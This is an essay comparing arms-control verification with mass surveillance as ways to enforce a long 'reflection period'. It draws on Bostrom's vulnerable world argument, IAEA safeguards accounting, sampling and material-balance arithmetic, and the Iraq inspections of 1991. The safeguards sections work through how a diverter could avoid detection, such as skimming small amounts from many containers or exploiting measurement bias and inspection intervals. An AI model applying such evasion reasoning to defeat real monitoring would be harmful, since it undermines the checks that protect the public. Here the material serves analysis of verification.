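# Arms-control verification as a model for monitoring activities rather than populations

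## Why a period of reflection seems to need surveillance, and how checking activities differs

States that agree to limit or give up a weapon rarely rely on each other's word. Inspectors visit bases and factories, satellites photograph missile fields, and seismometers detect underground explosions. This work, called verification, consists of gathering and judging evidence about whether a party is keeping an agreement. It covers a rather small part of human life, since inspectors who come to count missiles have no reason to examine unrelated businesses nearby.

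One proposal in moral philosophy is that humanity should hold back from certain irreversible steps, possibly for many thousands of years, while it works out what is worth doing. Somebody would have to make sure that nobody took those steps in the meantime, which raises the question of whether arms-control verification could work on a much larger scale. According to a well-known argument, stopping a determined few from causing a catastrophe would require surveillance of everyone.

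### The reflection period

The proposal is usually called the long reflection. William MacAskill, a moral philosopher then at Oxford, described it in two 2018 interviews, which *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects along with other early statements. MacAskill started from moral uncertainty. Aristotle thought hard about ethics and still defended slavery, so people today are probably making errors just as large without noticing, and it would be rash to spread a civilisation built on present values across the galaxy. He would have humanity first reduce the risk of extinction to practically nothing, then keep its options open while perhaps ten billion people debated what is of value. He thought ten thousand years of debate would use up almost none of a future lasting billions of years.

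Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, gave the idea a central place in his book *The Precipice* (2020). In the passage that *For A Deep Reflection* quotes, the reflection begins once humanity has secured its long-term survival and can take its time deciding which future it wants. The Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford research centre that closed in July 2025, included the idea in its research agenda but left open whether such a period is warranted and how to implement it.

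No one has set a length for the period of reflection. *Long reflection*, an entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, lists several estimates: Ord wrote of centuries or more, the Global Priorities Institute of perhaps tens of thousands of years, the writer Wei Dai of thousands or millions of years, and MacAskill, in his second interview, of perhaps a million years.

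The standard example of a forbidden step is settling other star systems. MacAskill also warned against telling obedient AI systems to work out what is right and then do it, which he thought reckless even for someone who believes in moral truth. It is less clear whether the ban would cover building superintelligence, since he expected the reflecting society to have far more intelligence available than ours does. Ord's general rule was to minimise lock-in. He thought humanity could take some bold steps before reaching a final answer, but it would need enough confidence in the broad outline of its aim before each step that might fix a large part of its future. Minor or plainly good activities could continue.

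MacAskill is now less committed to the scheme. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he treats it as one proposal for a more general goal, a society on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. His provisional list of what such a society would need still includes very low catastrophic risk, open options, and enough stability that nobody can easily overturn the arrangement.

Stocker (2020), in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, asks whether humanity could reach and sustain a period of reflection, and the economist Robin Hanson rejects the idea altogether. The EA Forum entry includes the objection that bringing existential risk close to zero would almost certainly require large, irreversible decisions about global governance and much else, which the reflection was supposed to precede. Establishing a permanent system of surveillance looks like such a decision.

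### Bostrom's argument

The case for such a system comes from a paper on a neighbouring subject, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. Bostrom's main example is a counterfactual about the nuclear chain reaction, which the physicist Leo Szilard conceived of in 1933. Suppose it had turned out that anyone could set one off with some glass, a metal object and a battery. Neither secrecy nor confiscation would work, because other people would sooner or later discover the method and the ingredients are in every house. Extortionists, nihilists and people who were merely curious would destroy many cities.

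The general hypothesis is that, at some level of technology, devastation becomes extremely likely unless civilisation leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals, no institution can reliably settle the gravest problems between states, and motives vary so widely that there are always some people, the "apocalyptic residual", who would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

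Bostrom goes through the milder remedies and finds them too weak for the glass-and-battery case. Censorship does not prevent rediscovery, and punishment does not deter people who accept their own ruin. Even changing people's motives buys little. He guesses that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows, to within several orders of magnitude, how many such people it would take to bring civilisation down. (Halving a number moves it by about 0.3 of an order of magnitude. If the unknown threshold could lie anywhere across three to six orders, the halving makes a difference in about 5 to 10 per cent of cases.)

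The remaining option is preventive policing, the ability to intercept anybody who begins to prepare an act of mass destruction. At full strength it looks like Bostrom's "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. Software interprets the feed in real time and passes suspicious scenes to an officer, who can question the wearer or send a drone or a police unit. Bostrom calculates that if the cost fell to about $140 a person a year, the system could cover the whole world for less than 1 per cent of world output. At that price, covering 8 billion people would cost about $1.1 trillion a year. Since a black ball might emerge with only days or hours of warning, states would have to build the system beforehand, even if they only kept it on standby.

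The paper claims that a general ability to survive black balls would require far stronger policing and global governance. It treats this as one reason in their favour, to weigh against other considerations, and does not judge the overall balance. After Bostrom gave a TED talk on the subject, the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell published a report headlined *Mass surveillance could save us from extinction, claims Professor*. In that report, Bostrom said the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance" and granted that surveillance carries massive risks.

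Bostrom lists some of those others. Despots could protect themselves from rebellion, an intolerant majority could impose its view on all of life, and people who know that everything they say is recorded might grow guarded and conventional. That last effect would be particularly harmful to a reflection period, which exists so that people can argue themselves out of mistaken values. Doing so would usually have to start with somebody holding an unpopular opinion. Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, takes the hypothesis seriously but doubts that any benefit would outweigh the harms. He wonders whether people could design a "provably beneficial" surveillance that suppresses catastrophic acts while guaranteeing liberties as good as today's or better, but he leaves the design to later work.

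Bostrom was writing about catastrophes, so applying his argument to a reflection period takes a fairly short inference. MacAskill's first condition is that the risk of extinction stays near zero for the whole period, and one person with a sufficiently destructive technology, which Bostrom calls a "black ball", is enough to break it. One person could also break the ban on irreversible steps if those steps ever become easy, because over ten thousand years somebody will want to take them.

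### When the means are scarce

The argument for watching everyone depends on the means of destruction being cheap and widely available. Real nuclear weapons need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both are hard to make. Nine states have the weapons, and as far as anyone knows no private group ever has. Nielsen recounts that the American weapon designer Ted Taylor thought a crude bomb would be alarmingly simple to build for anyone who already had the plutonium. Plutonium is therefore a chokepoint, a scarce material that the forbidden activity requires, and tracking it greatly reduces the need to track physicists.

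Bostrom names three factors that determine whether surveillance could work against a given technology: how long it takes to put the technology to destructive use, how observable the actions involved are, and whether an observer can tell them apart from behaviour that nobody wants to prohibit. He applies these factors to people, but they apply just as well to buildings. A uranium enrichment plant does well on the first two because it is slow to build and hard to hide, but less well on the third because it can also make fuel for power stations. The device made of glass, metal and a battery does badly on all three.

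Chokepoints can weaken, and people can also create new ones. Bostrom would discourage research into enriching uranium by laser, because any method that needs less energy or a smaller plant lowers the barrier to making nuclear weapons. He also suggests that a few closely monitored firms could sell DNA synthesis as a service, instead of anybody being able to buy a synthesis machine. He thinks such measures would protect against only some scenarios, and perhaps only for a time.

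Bostrom proposes a different remedy for dangers that come from states. His example is "safe first strike", a world in which a nuclear power that attacks first can expect to get away with it. He thinks watching citizens would not obviously help and might make things worse, given how much the bloodiest wars have owed to the modern state's powers of control. His most obvious remedy is to order the dismantling of all nuclear weapons and set up an inspection regime "with whatever level of intrusiveness is necessary" to ensure that nobody rebuilds them. This is arms control, except that Bostrom assumes a global authority that can compel every state, whereas inspectors have mostly worked under treaties that states chose to sign.

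### The arithmetic of false alarms

Activity monitoring checks particular facilities, materials or events for a forbidden act, while population surveillance watches people in general to find the few who commit it. Both look for conduct (the Panopticon, too, classifies what the wearer's hands are doing), but they differ greatly in how much innocent conduct the watchers must sort through. The arithmetic below illustrates the difference using hypothetical rates that describe no real system.

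Suppose a system screens 8 billion people and raises a false alarm for one innocent person in a million, which would be a very good error rate. It would produce 8,000 false alarms. If 100 people really are plotting and the system catches all of them, 100 of its 8,100 alarms are real, or about 1.2 per cent. Running the system daily at the same error rate would produce 8,000 false alarms a day.

If 1,000 sites could host the forbidden activity, a much cruder check that is wrong about one innocent site in a hundred would produce ten false alarms. That is eight hundred times fewer, even though the error rate is ten thousand times higher. Each false alarm also concerns a site rather than a person. Inspectors can go back, take more samples and ask for the records, and nobody need be under arrest in the meantime.

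Bostrom gives figures that help in judging the first case. He mentions, as an extreme measure that states might adopt, locking people up in advance whenever unreliable indicators suggest a greater than 1 per cent chance that they will attempt to destroy a city. An alarm that indicated a 1.2 per cent chance would meet that threshold. He also expects that after a few great cities had been destroyed, the public would strongly support jailing a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. The example above has eighty, so it is consistent with his view, and a frightened public might well accept it. But a reflection period would have to last through centuries in which no city was destroyed, and it is much harder to imagine people tolerating eighty wrongful detentions per plotter then.

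The comparison is sensitive to its inputs. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which makes over 8,000 people worldwide. If 8,000 were plotting at once and the system caught them all, about half of its alarms would be real. The figure of 1,000 sites assumes that the inspectors know of every site. If a violator can build a secret one anywhere, inspectors have to search a whole country instead of a list of addresses, and checking activities loses much of its advantage.

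### How verification works

UNIDIR and VERTIC's *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the United Nations' disarmament research institute and a London research centre, describes monitoring as the part of verification that collects information, and the rest as judgement. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011), a briefing for the US Congress, starts the process earlier, with the treaty's wording, since nobody can check a limit that the text does not define. The American–Russian treaty of 2002 capped deployed warheads without an agreed definition of which warheads counted, so neither side could confirm the other's number. A total ban is usually easier to check than a limit, because any forbidden object is a breach. This was one reason the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to ban their intermediate-range missiles entirely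 in 1987.

Each party then declares what it holds and where, which gives the other side specific claims to check. Under the New START treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, the United States and Russia exchanged over 1,700 notifications in the eleven months after February 2011.

Inspectors check the declarations on site. In those same months American teams made 16 inspections in Russia and Russian teams made 17 in the United States. Under the older START treaty of 1991, inspectors could arrive at short notice and check that a deployed missile carried no more warheads than the database listed. Hosts worry about what else inspectors might see, so some treaties allow managed access, in which the host may cover unrelated equipment or switch off certain computers as long as the inspectors can still check what they came to check.

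Satellites, radars and listening posts, which treaties call national technical means, supply most of the information used to verify American–Russian agreements. Both countries would operate them even without a treaty, but in the treaties of 1972 each side promised not to interfere with the other's instruments or hide forces from them. According to the Congressional Research Service, an intelligence agency wants to know as much as it can about an adversary, while a verifier needs only the facts that show whether forces are within the agreed limits.

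Analysts then compare sources and try to clear up ambiguities, some of which always remain, and political leaders decide whether the findings amount to a breach. The leaders also choose how to respond. They can raise the matter privately, build up their own forces to cancel the violator's gain, or leave the treaty. Verification does not include this response and cannot replace it. During the 1970s and 1980s, many American analysts opposed treaties with the Soviet Union, arguing that Washington would not respond even to cheating it had detected.

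The checks cover capabilities, regardless of intentions. UNIDIR and VERTIC note that the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, spends enormous resources on states of which only a tiny minority might ever cheat. This is expensive, but nobody has to guess who the wrongdoers are, as they would when screening a population.

### Detection in time

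No treaty is perfectly verifiable. The handbook's key test is whether the system has a reasonable chance of detecting a militarily significant violation in time to act. In the 1970s, American officials called a treaty "adequately" verifiable if it roughly met this standard. The Reagan administration asked for "effective" verification, which would also catch smaller breaches that did political harm, though the Congressional Research Service finds that the two standards were very similar in practice. Paul Nitze, who had negotiated for Reagan, told the Senate in 1988 that he had high but not perfect confidence in the missile treaty's verification measures.

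Imperfect detection can still deter cheating, because a cheat does not know whether or when inspectors will notice, and hiding a programme means building or altering facilities at extra cost. Deterrence fails against a party that does not mind getting caught, and for that case UNIDIR and VERTIC stress detecting the preparations early.

A reflection period would need a stricter reading of "in time". If a state hides some extra missiles, its rival can restore the balance by deploying more of its own. An irreversible step leaves no such remedy, so monitors would have to notice the attempt, and somebody would have to stop it, before the violator finished. The time available depends on the breakout time, which is how long a violator needs to get from breach to usable result. Inspections every few months may be enough if the breakout time is years, but if it is an afternoon, inspectors are no use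 and Bostrom's argument applies in full.

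## IAEA safeguards and the counting of nuclear material

The breakout time for a nuclear weapon depends mainly on how long it takes to get the material. Natural uranium is more than 99 per cent uranium-238, which cannot sustain an explosive chain reaction. Only about 0.7 per cent is uranium-235, the kind a bomb needs, and an enrichment plant must raise that share, usually to around 90 per cent, by spinning uranium gas in thousands of centrifuges. Plutonium hardly exists in nature. A reactor produces it by irradiating uranium, and a reprocessing plant then dissolves the used fuel behind thick shielding and separates the plutonium chemically. Enrichment and reprocessing plants are large, expensive and few. More than 415 power reactors are working worldwide, according to CNN's *Nuclear Power/IAEA Fast Facts* (2026), but only a small number of countries enrich uranium or reprocess fuel.

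Nuclear material is also unusually easy to account for. Uranium and the main kind of plutonium decay so slowly that a kilogram sealed in a can today will still be very nearly a kilogram in a century. Both give off radiation at characteristic energies, so an inspector can often check a container without opening it. Plutonium can't multiply like microbes or be copied like a computer file, so removing 8 kg from a building leaves its stock 8 kg short.

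*The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism* (Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea, 2020) traces the counting of nuclear material to the countries that first exported reactors and fuel, some of which sent inspectors to check how buyers used them. The IAEA, founded in 1957, gradually took over this work. It first applied safeguards in 1959, to a Japanese research reactor running on Canadian uranium. At that stage, the checks covered particular supplied items, and anything a country had built for itself could fall outside them.

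The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, requires every member without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities. The model for these comprehensive safeguards agreements is the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), usually known as INFCIRC/153. Its stated objective is the timely detection of any diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material, and deterrence through the risk of early detection. This objective does not include a guarantee of prevention, and the American, British and Canadian leaders who first called for safeguards in 1945 had already conceded that no such system could guarantee protection against a nation bent on aggression.

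### The agreement step by step

The state first sends the IAEA a report listing all its nuclear material subject to safeguards, due within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect. The IAEA builds a single inventory from this report. Mines and ore mills are outside the system, and full accounting begins once the uranium is pure enough to make into fuel or to enrich. The state also describes each facility's layout, capacity and flow of material, and for a new plant it must do so before nuclear material enters. Inspectors may visit to check the description against the facility.

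Each facility then becomes one or more material balance areas. A material balance area is a zone small and well defined enough that the operator can measure everything entering and leaving it and can take stock of what is inside. The operator keeps the records, the state reports changes to the IAEA within 30 days of the end of each month, and from time to time the staff take a physical inventory. The central calculation is ordinary bookkeeping:

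material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

Suppose a fuel plant starts with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 300 kg and ships 280 kg. The plant should then have 520 kg on its books. If the staff find 518.5 kg, then 1.5 kg is unaccounted for. Somebody may have stolen it, but it is more likely to be stuck in pipes and filters, or to be the sum of many small weighing errors. For each area, the IAEA reports the amount unaccounted for and the limits of its accuracy as its technical conclusion.

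A state that wanted to divert plutonium could falsify its accounts so that they balanced, for instance by overstating how much is in storage. Inspectors therefore take their own measurements. They can weigh containers, measure the radiation they emit, check the calibration of the operator's instruments, and take duplicate samples for chemical analysis in the IAEA's laboratories.

Measuring everything again at each visit would be slow, so inspectors use devices to maintain continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of where the material is. After measuring a container's contents, they put a tamper-indicating seal on it, and if the seal is intact at the next visit they can normally rely on the earlier measurement. Cameras watch places such as the ponds where used fuel cools. An older IAEA paper for its General Conference also lists monitors for movement, radiation and reactor power. A power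 monitor is useful because a state could misuse a declared reactor without removing any declared fuel, by putting undeclared uranium in or around the core to make plutonium. Carlson and colleagues give this as an example of diversion under the early rules.

Routine inspections have narrow limits. Inspectors can visit only agreed strategic points and see only the relevant records. They give 24 hours' notice at plants handling plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent, and a week's notice at most other places. They can also make some visits at random without notice. The host can send an escort and object to particular inspectors. Inspectors cannot operate equipment or give orders to staff.

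INFCIRC/153 also caps inspection effort, using a unit called the effective kilogram. A kilogram of plutonium counts as one. For uranium enriched to at least 1 per cent, the number of effective kilograms is the weight in kilograms times the square of the enrichment, so 100 kg at 90 per cent counts as 81 and 100 kg at 5 per cent counts as a quarter of one. A reactor can receive at most 50 inspector-days of routine inspection a year. For a plant handling plutonium, the ceiling is 30 times the square root of its effective kilograms, and never less than 450 days. A plant that processed 8,000 kg a year could therefore receive about 2,700 inspector-days, equivalent to nine inspectors working there full time. A site with no more than five effective kilograms can receive at most one routine inspection a year.

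### What the yearly conclusion covers

The IAEA publishes its safeguards conclusions every year. For 2025, it applied safeguards in 190 states and drew conclusions for 179, according to *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم* on the Egyptian news site elbalad.news. It concluded that all nuclear material had remained in peaceful activities in 75 of those 179 states. For another 95 states with comprehensive agreements, it concluded this only for declared material.

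Those two findings differ because a state's declarations can be correct without being complete. Its accounts may balance even if it has other nuclear material that it never declared. The IAEA gives the broader assurance only where a state has also accepted the Additional Protocol, a later agreement that helps inspectors look for undeclared sites, and only after it has finished evaluating that state.

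The IAEA also needs access to draw a conclusion. It drew none for 2025 about eleven states with little or no declared nuclear activity, because they still had an old form of agreement that exempts them from much of the checking. In Iran, it could draw no conclusion about declared material it had been unable to verify, including 440 kg of highly enriched uranium, according to a statement to its board published by the UK government (2026).

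The five nuclear-armed members of the treaty (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) are a much larger exception. They volunteer facilities, the IAEA selects some to inspect, and the states may withdraw material from safeguards. States without nuclear weapons may also take material out of safeguards for a non-explosive military use, such as fuelling a submarine, if they first make an arrangement with the IAEA. During a reflection period, the most capable states would be the most able to take an irreversible step, so a system that largely exempted them would leave out the parties that most needed checking.

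### How much material, and how soon

The IAEA sets its detection goals in significant quantities and pairs each with a timeliness goal, the period within which inspectors should be able to detect a diversion.

| Material | Significant quantity | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | One month |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | Three months |
| Fresh highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
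| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |
| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes | One year |

Uranium counts as highly enriched if it contains 20 per cent or more uranium-235 (IAEA, 2026). The agency cited the one-month goal for this material in a July 2025 letter to Iran (IAEA, 2025).

A bomb can contain less nuclear material than a significant quantity. The Nagasaki bomb used about 6 kg of plutonium, and the significant quantity of 8 kg allows for some loss during manufacture. A skilled weapon maker could use less, so these figures are best read as planning targets.

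The timeliness goals roughly follow the time a state would need to turn each material into the metal parts of a weapon. The IAEA estimates that this would take seven to ten days for plutonium metal, one to three weeks for plutonium oxide, one to three months for plutonium in used fuel, and longer for low-enriched uranium, which needs further enrichment first. A state that emptied a store of plutonium metal the day after a monthly inspection might therefore have its components ready before the next one, provided it had prepared everything else and no camera or seal revealed the removal sooner.

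### How many containers to check

Inspectors do not need to measure every container in a store, because a state that cannot predict their choice runs a calculable risk. Suppose there are N containers, D of them are missing their contents, and the inspectors check n at random. Then

chance of finding at least one = 1 − C(N−D, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that all n checks fall on intact containers.

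If a store holds 100 containers, each with 2 kg of plutonium, a state that wants one significant quantity has to empty four of them. If inspectors check 44 containers, the state goes undetected only if all four empty ones are among the 56 unchecked. The chance of that is 56/100 × 55/99 × 54/98 × 53/97, or about 9 per cent, so the inspectors have a 91 per cent chance of catching it. Checking 10 containers gives them a 35 per cent chance and checking 20 gives 60 per cent, while reaching 99 per cent requires checking 68.

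A larger store needs a larger sample. If four of 1,000 such containers were empty, inspectors would have to check about 437 to have a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. An opinion poll estimates a proportion, so it needs much the same sample size in a small country as in a large one. Inspectors are looking for a fixed amount of plutonium, which is a smaller proportion of a larger store.

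Packaging makes a large difference. If the original 200 kg were in 2,000 cans of 100 g each, the state would have to empty 80 cans to get its 8 kg. Inspectors who checked 56 of the 2,000 cans would then have a 90 per cent chance of finding an empty one.

A cleverer thief would take 80 g from each of the 100 large containers. Each would then be short by only 4 per cent, which a quick radiation reading might not show. Inspectors can make crude checks on many containers and very precise ones on a few, since a single precise measurement would reveal this kind of theft. The formula also assumes that the list of containers is complete and that nobody can refill an empty one after inspectors choose it but before they check it, which is one reason for the seals.

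### Plants where the plutonium flows

Sampling works well when the material comes in separate items, such as cans or fuel assemblies. At a reprocessing plant, plutonium moves through tanks and pipes as a liquid and leaves as a powder, so inspectors have to rely on measurements instead of counting items.

At its design capacity, Japan's Rokkasho plant would separate roughly 8 tonnes of plutonium a year. If the error in the yearly balance were 1 per cent, the uncertainty would be 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. If that 80 kg were one standard deviation, the usual measure of the spread of errors, inspectors who accepted a false alarm in one balance out of twenty would have to ignore any gap below about 130 kg. They would have a 95 per cent chance of noticing a theft only if it came to about 260 kg, enough for more than thirty bombs by the IAEA's own measure.

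The effect of a measurement error depends on whether it is random or systematic. If the plant measured 100 batches of 80 kg and each measurement was wrong by 1 per cent in a random direction, most of the errors would cancel and the total would be uncertain by only about 8 kg. But an instrument that reads 1 per cent high does so for every batch, and repeating the measurement does not remove the bias. For this reason, INFCIRC/153 requires records of both random and systematic errors.

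One reply is to calculate the material balance more often. The plant handles about 154 kg a week, and a 1 per cent measurement error on that is about 1.5 kg, so a sudden loss of 8 kg should be detectable. Weekly balances do improve detection, but by less than this calculation suggests, because every balance must include an estimate of the plutonium still inside the equipment, and the error in that estimate does not shrink with the interval. Calculating 52 balances a year instead of one also produces more false alarms.

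Frequent balances are much less useful against a thief who takes small amounts over a long time. Stealing 8 kg over a year means taking about 154 g a week, a tenth of the weekly error. Adding up the weekly figures would help if the errors were independent, because the yearly uncertainty would fall to around 11 kg. But if one badly calibrated instrument is wrong in the same direction every week, the yearly uncertainty is still 80 kg.

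The other reply is containment and surveillance. Thick concrete surrounds the plutonium, the building has few exits, and cameras and radiation detectors can cover each of them. Inspectors can then judge whether any plutonium has left without knowing exactly how much is inside. This helps a great deal if they know about every exit, so it is useful to examine a plant while it is under construction. If the cameras fail for a week, though, the fallback is to measure everything again, which brings back the problem of the 80 kg. At a large plant, confidence that nobody has taken 8 kg depends mostly on the walls and the instruments around them. That confidence is hard to express as a probability, which can be done for a storeroom.

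Few plants of this kind exist, and a treaty could close them. Inspectors would then only need to check that a plant was not running, which is far easier than accounting for eight tonnes of material to within eight kilograms. A reflection period could use the same approach wherever the legitimate form of a dangerous activity is hard to measure and people can do without it.

### Size and cost

The IAEA's safeguards system is small. In 2025 the agency carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications at more than 1,400 facilities and other locations. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) adds that it collected nearly 1,000 samples, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras, verified more than 24,000 seals and bought over 2,800 commercial satellite images. Inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field in 2023, according to the trade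 magazine Nuclear Engineering International. That is an average of about 38 inspectors on site worldwide each day.

CNN puts the IAEA's entire staff at about 2,500, including people who work on reactor safety, nuclear medicine and other matters unrelated to safeguards. Even that total is only one employee for every 3.2 million people worldwide.

The regular budget for safeguards has been about €150 million a year in the 2020s, or about two euro cents for each of the world's 8 billion people. Bostrom's wearable surveillance system would cost about $140 per person each year, several thousand times as much.

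The figure of two cents a head excludes some costs. Under INFCIRC/153 each side generally bears its own expenses, so states and plant operators pay for the record-keeping, the measurements and the staff who deal with inspectors. Governments also pay for the intelligence that sometimes helps inspectors decide where to look. Even if the full cost were ten times the IAEA's budget, it would be only about twenty cents a head.

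Even this modest budget is under pressure. Massimo Aparo, who heads the IAEA's safeguards department, writes in World Nuclear News' *Viewpoint* that its operating environment is more financially strained than ever. The IAEA reported that the amount of nuclear material under safeguards was still growing in 2024, and Aparo expects the workload to grow with it. A system that has to last for centuries would need steadier funding than IAEA safeguards have had in their first seventy years.

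### What inspectors learn about private persons

Inspectors learn very little about private persons. The state gives the IAEA each facility's name and business address, and says which part of the organisation is responsible for accounting for nuclear material. When a user keeps nuclear material outside a facility, as a university laboratory might, the state gives the user's name and business address and a general description of how the material is used. The state can ask the IAEA to exempt the gram quantities inside some measuring instruments.

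INFCIRC/153 limits the agency to the minimum information it needs and forbids it to share what it learns, with narrow exceptions for its own board and staff and for summaries that the states concerned agree to publish. A state may keep especially sensitive designs on its own premises and let inspectors read them there. The cameras record employees who walk past a fuel pond but do not track them outside the facility. Inspectors give up more privacy in one respect than the people at the sites they inspect, because the host state receives each inspector's name, nationality and qualifications before deciding whether to admit them.

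IAEA safeguards address diversion by states. The state that holds plutonium is responsible for protecting it from individual thieves, and this does involve monitoring individuals, with background checks on employees, searches at the gate and armed guards. These measures are intrusive, but they fall mainly on people who have chosen to work with plutonium and leave nearly everyone else alone.

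## Iraq, where inspectors missed a weapons programme and later rightly found none

Every calculation about seals, samples and material balances starts from a list that the state supplies. Iraq's list was accurate for the items on it, but it omitted a large weapons programme that the country built during the 1980s. After Iraq lost a war in 1991, inspectors with almost unlimited rights of access found the programme and dismantled it. They returned in 2002 and correctly reported no sign that it had been revived, but the United States and its allies invaded anyway. The case tests routine safeguards against a state that lies, very intrusive inspections against a state that obstructs them, and the willingness of governments to believe an accurate report that no programme exists.

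### Tuwaitha before 1991

Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969, and the IAEA inspected its declared nuclear material twice a year at Tuwaitha, a research centre south of Baghdad. A speaker in *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, an interview series from the American national laboratory PNNL, recalls that inspectors could enter four places there: two research reactors, a fuel store and a small fuel-making laboratory. The site had hundreds of buildings and was surrounded by an earth bank at least 30 metres high, which Iraq built after Israeli aircraft destroyed a reactor there in 1981.

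According to the same speaker, every part of the weapons programme began at Tuwaitha. The inspectors were therefore visiting the right site, and their accounts of the declared material were correct. However, Thorne (1992) estimates in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* that they were seeing not much more than a quarter of it. Thorne led one of the inspection teams that later went through the rest of the site.

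Iraq's largest effort went into electromagnetic isotope separation, a way of enriching uranium that the United States had used in the Second World War. A machine called a calutron gives uranium atoms an electric charge and fires them through a magnetic field, which bends their path into a curve of radius

r = √(2mV/q) / B

where m is the atom's mass, V the accelerating voltage, q the charge and B the strength of the field. Uranium-238 is about 1.3 per cent heavier than uranium-235, and the radius depends on the square root of the mass, so its curve is about 0.64 per cent wider. If the radius is one metre, the two kinds of uranium land about 13 mm apart after half a circle, and a well-placed collector catches mostly uranium-235. Each machine handles very little material, so a plant needs many of them, with huge magnets and a great deal of electricity.

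The United States gave up the method once it had a cheaper one, and many people later called it obsolete. Thorne objects that computers and particle accelerators had improved greatly since the 1940s, and that a government that wants a bomb may not care about cost. The leads that national intelligence services passed to the IAEA in 1991 pointed to a different method, the gas centrifuge. Iraq was also working on centrifuges, so the leads were correct but incomplete. Anyone who relies on chokepoints has to know all the routes to the forbidden result, including those that engineers have abandoned.

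In *Timeline Iraq*, Baute (2004), then head of the IAEA's Iraq office, argues that there were signs of the weapons programme. The agency would have known more about what Iraq apparently intended if it had been able to combine a fuller Iraqi declaration with open sources from the late 1980s and information from other governments. In practice, the inspectors who had access to Tuwaitha had few leads to follow, and the intelligence services had some leads but could not visit the site.

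Iraq also planned to misuse material that inspectors knew about. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it began a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium from its safeguarded reactor fuel for a weapon. Inspectors visited only twice a year, so a state that started the day after a visit would have had almost six months before the next, far longer than the one-month goal that the IAEA now sets for fresh fuel of this kind. The Gulf War began before Iraq had made a weapon, and the IAEA later found that it had accounted for all this fuel and removed it, according to the Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation into the 2003 war. Without the war, inspectors would presumably have discovered the missing fuel at their next visit, but it might have been too late to prevent Iraq from making a weapon.

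### Inspections under resolution 687

In April 1991 the United Nations Security Council passed Resolution 687, which set the terms of the ceasefire. Iraq had to declare and give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons work and its longer-range missiles. The IAEA formed an Action Team for the nuclear part, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), handled the rest and helped the IAEA with transport and intelligence. Inspectors had the right to go anywhere at any time, demand documents and question anyone. The Council gave the IAEA 45 days to plan the removal of Iraq's nuclear capability and 45 more to carry it out. Iraq's obstruction made this timetable impossible, and inspectors were still at work in late 1998.

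In its first declaration, on 18 April, Iraq denied having any material usable in weapons. Thorne recounts that when the first team reached Tuwaitha in May, bombs had hit the centre of every important building. In one area, somebody had wrecked the ruins further and scattered debris from elsewhere to hide what had been there. Iraqi staff did show the team the farmland pits where they had buried the irradiated reactor fuel. At Tarmiya, which Iraq described as a transformer factory, the inspectors noticed an enormous electricity supply and rows of identical distribution cabinets, which made no sense for such a factory.

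Soon after the team left, reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large discs near Tuwaitha. People who had worked on the American wartime calutrons studied the inspectors' pictures of Tarmiya, and it became clear that the discs were magnets. A second team traced them to a military camp, where guards kept it out for three days while the equipment disappeared. The team arrived at the next camp without warning. Guards again blocked the gate, but two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by the back. Two others drove through village markets to catch up with it and photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles loaded with calutron parts. Iraqi personnel fired warning shots, according to *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons* (1998), the Federation of American Scientists' summary of IAEA reports.

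On 7 July 1991, Iraq admitted working on three methods of uranium enrichment, and that month it also declared nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported. It still denied designing a weapon. In September, inspectors acting on intelligence searched two buildings in central Baghdad and seized documents. Iraqi officials took most of them back for about six hours and removed the papers on weapon design. The next day, they stopped the team in a car park and held it there for several days. The documents that the inspectors kept included a progress report on an implosion bomb. In October, Iraq conceded that it had built its Al Atheer centre partly for weapons work.

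The Action Team demolished more than 50,000 square metres of floor space and destroyed or disabled over 1,900 items. By February 1994 it had removed all known weapon-usable material. FAS reports that Iraq itself had produced only a few grams of such material. About five grams was plutonium from material irradiated in one of the reactors under safeguards, which shows that Iraq had hidden some of its work even in the inspected part of Tuwaitha.

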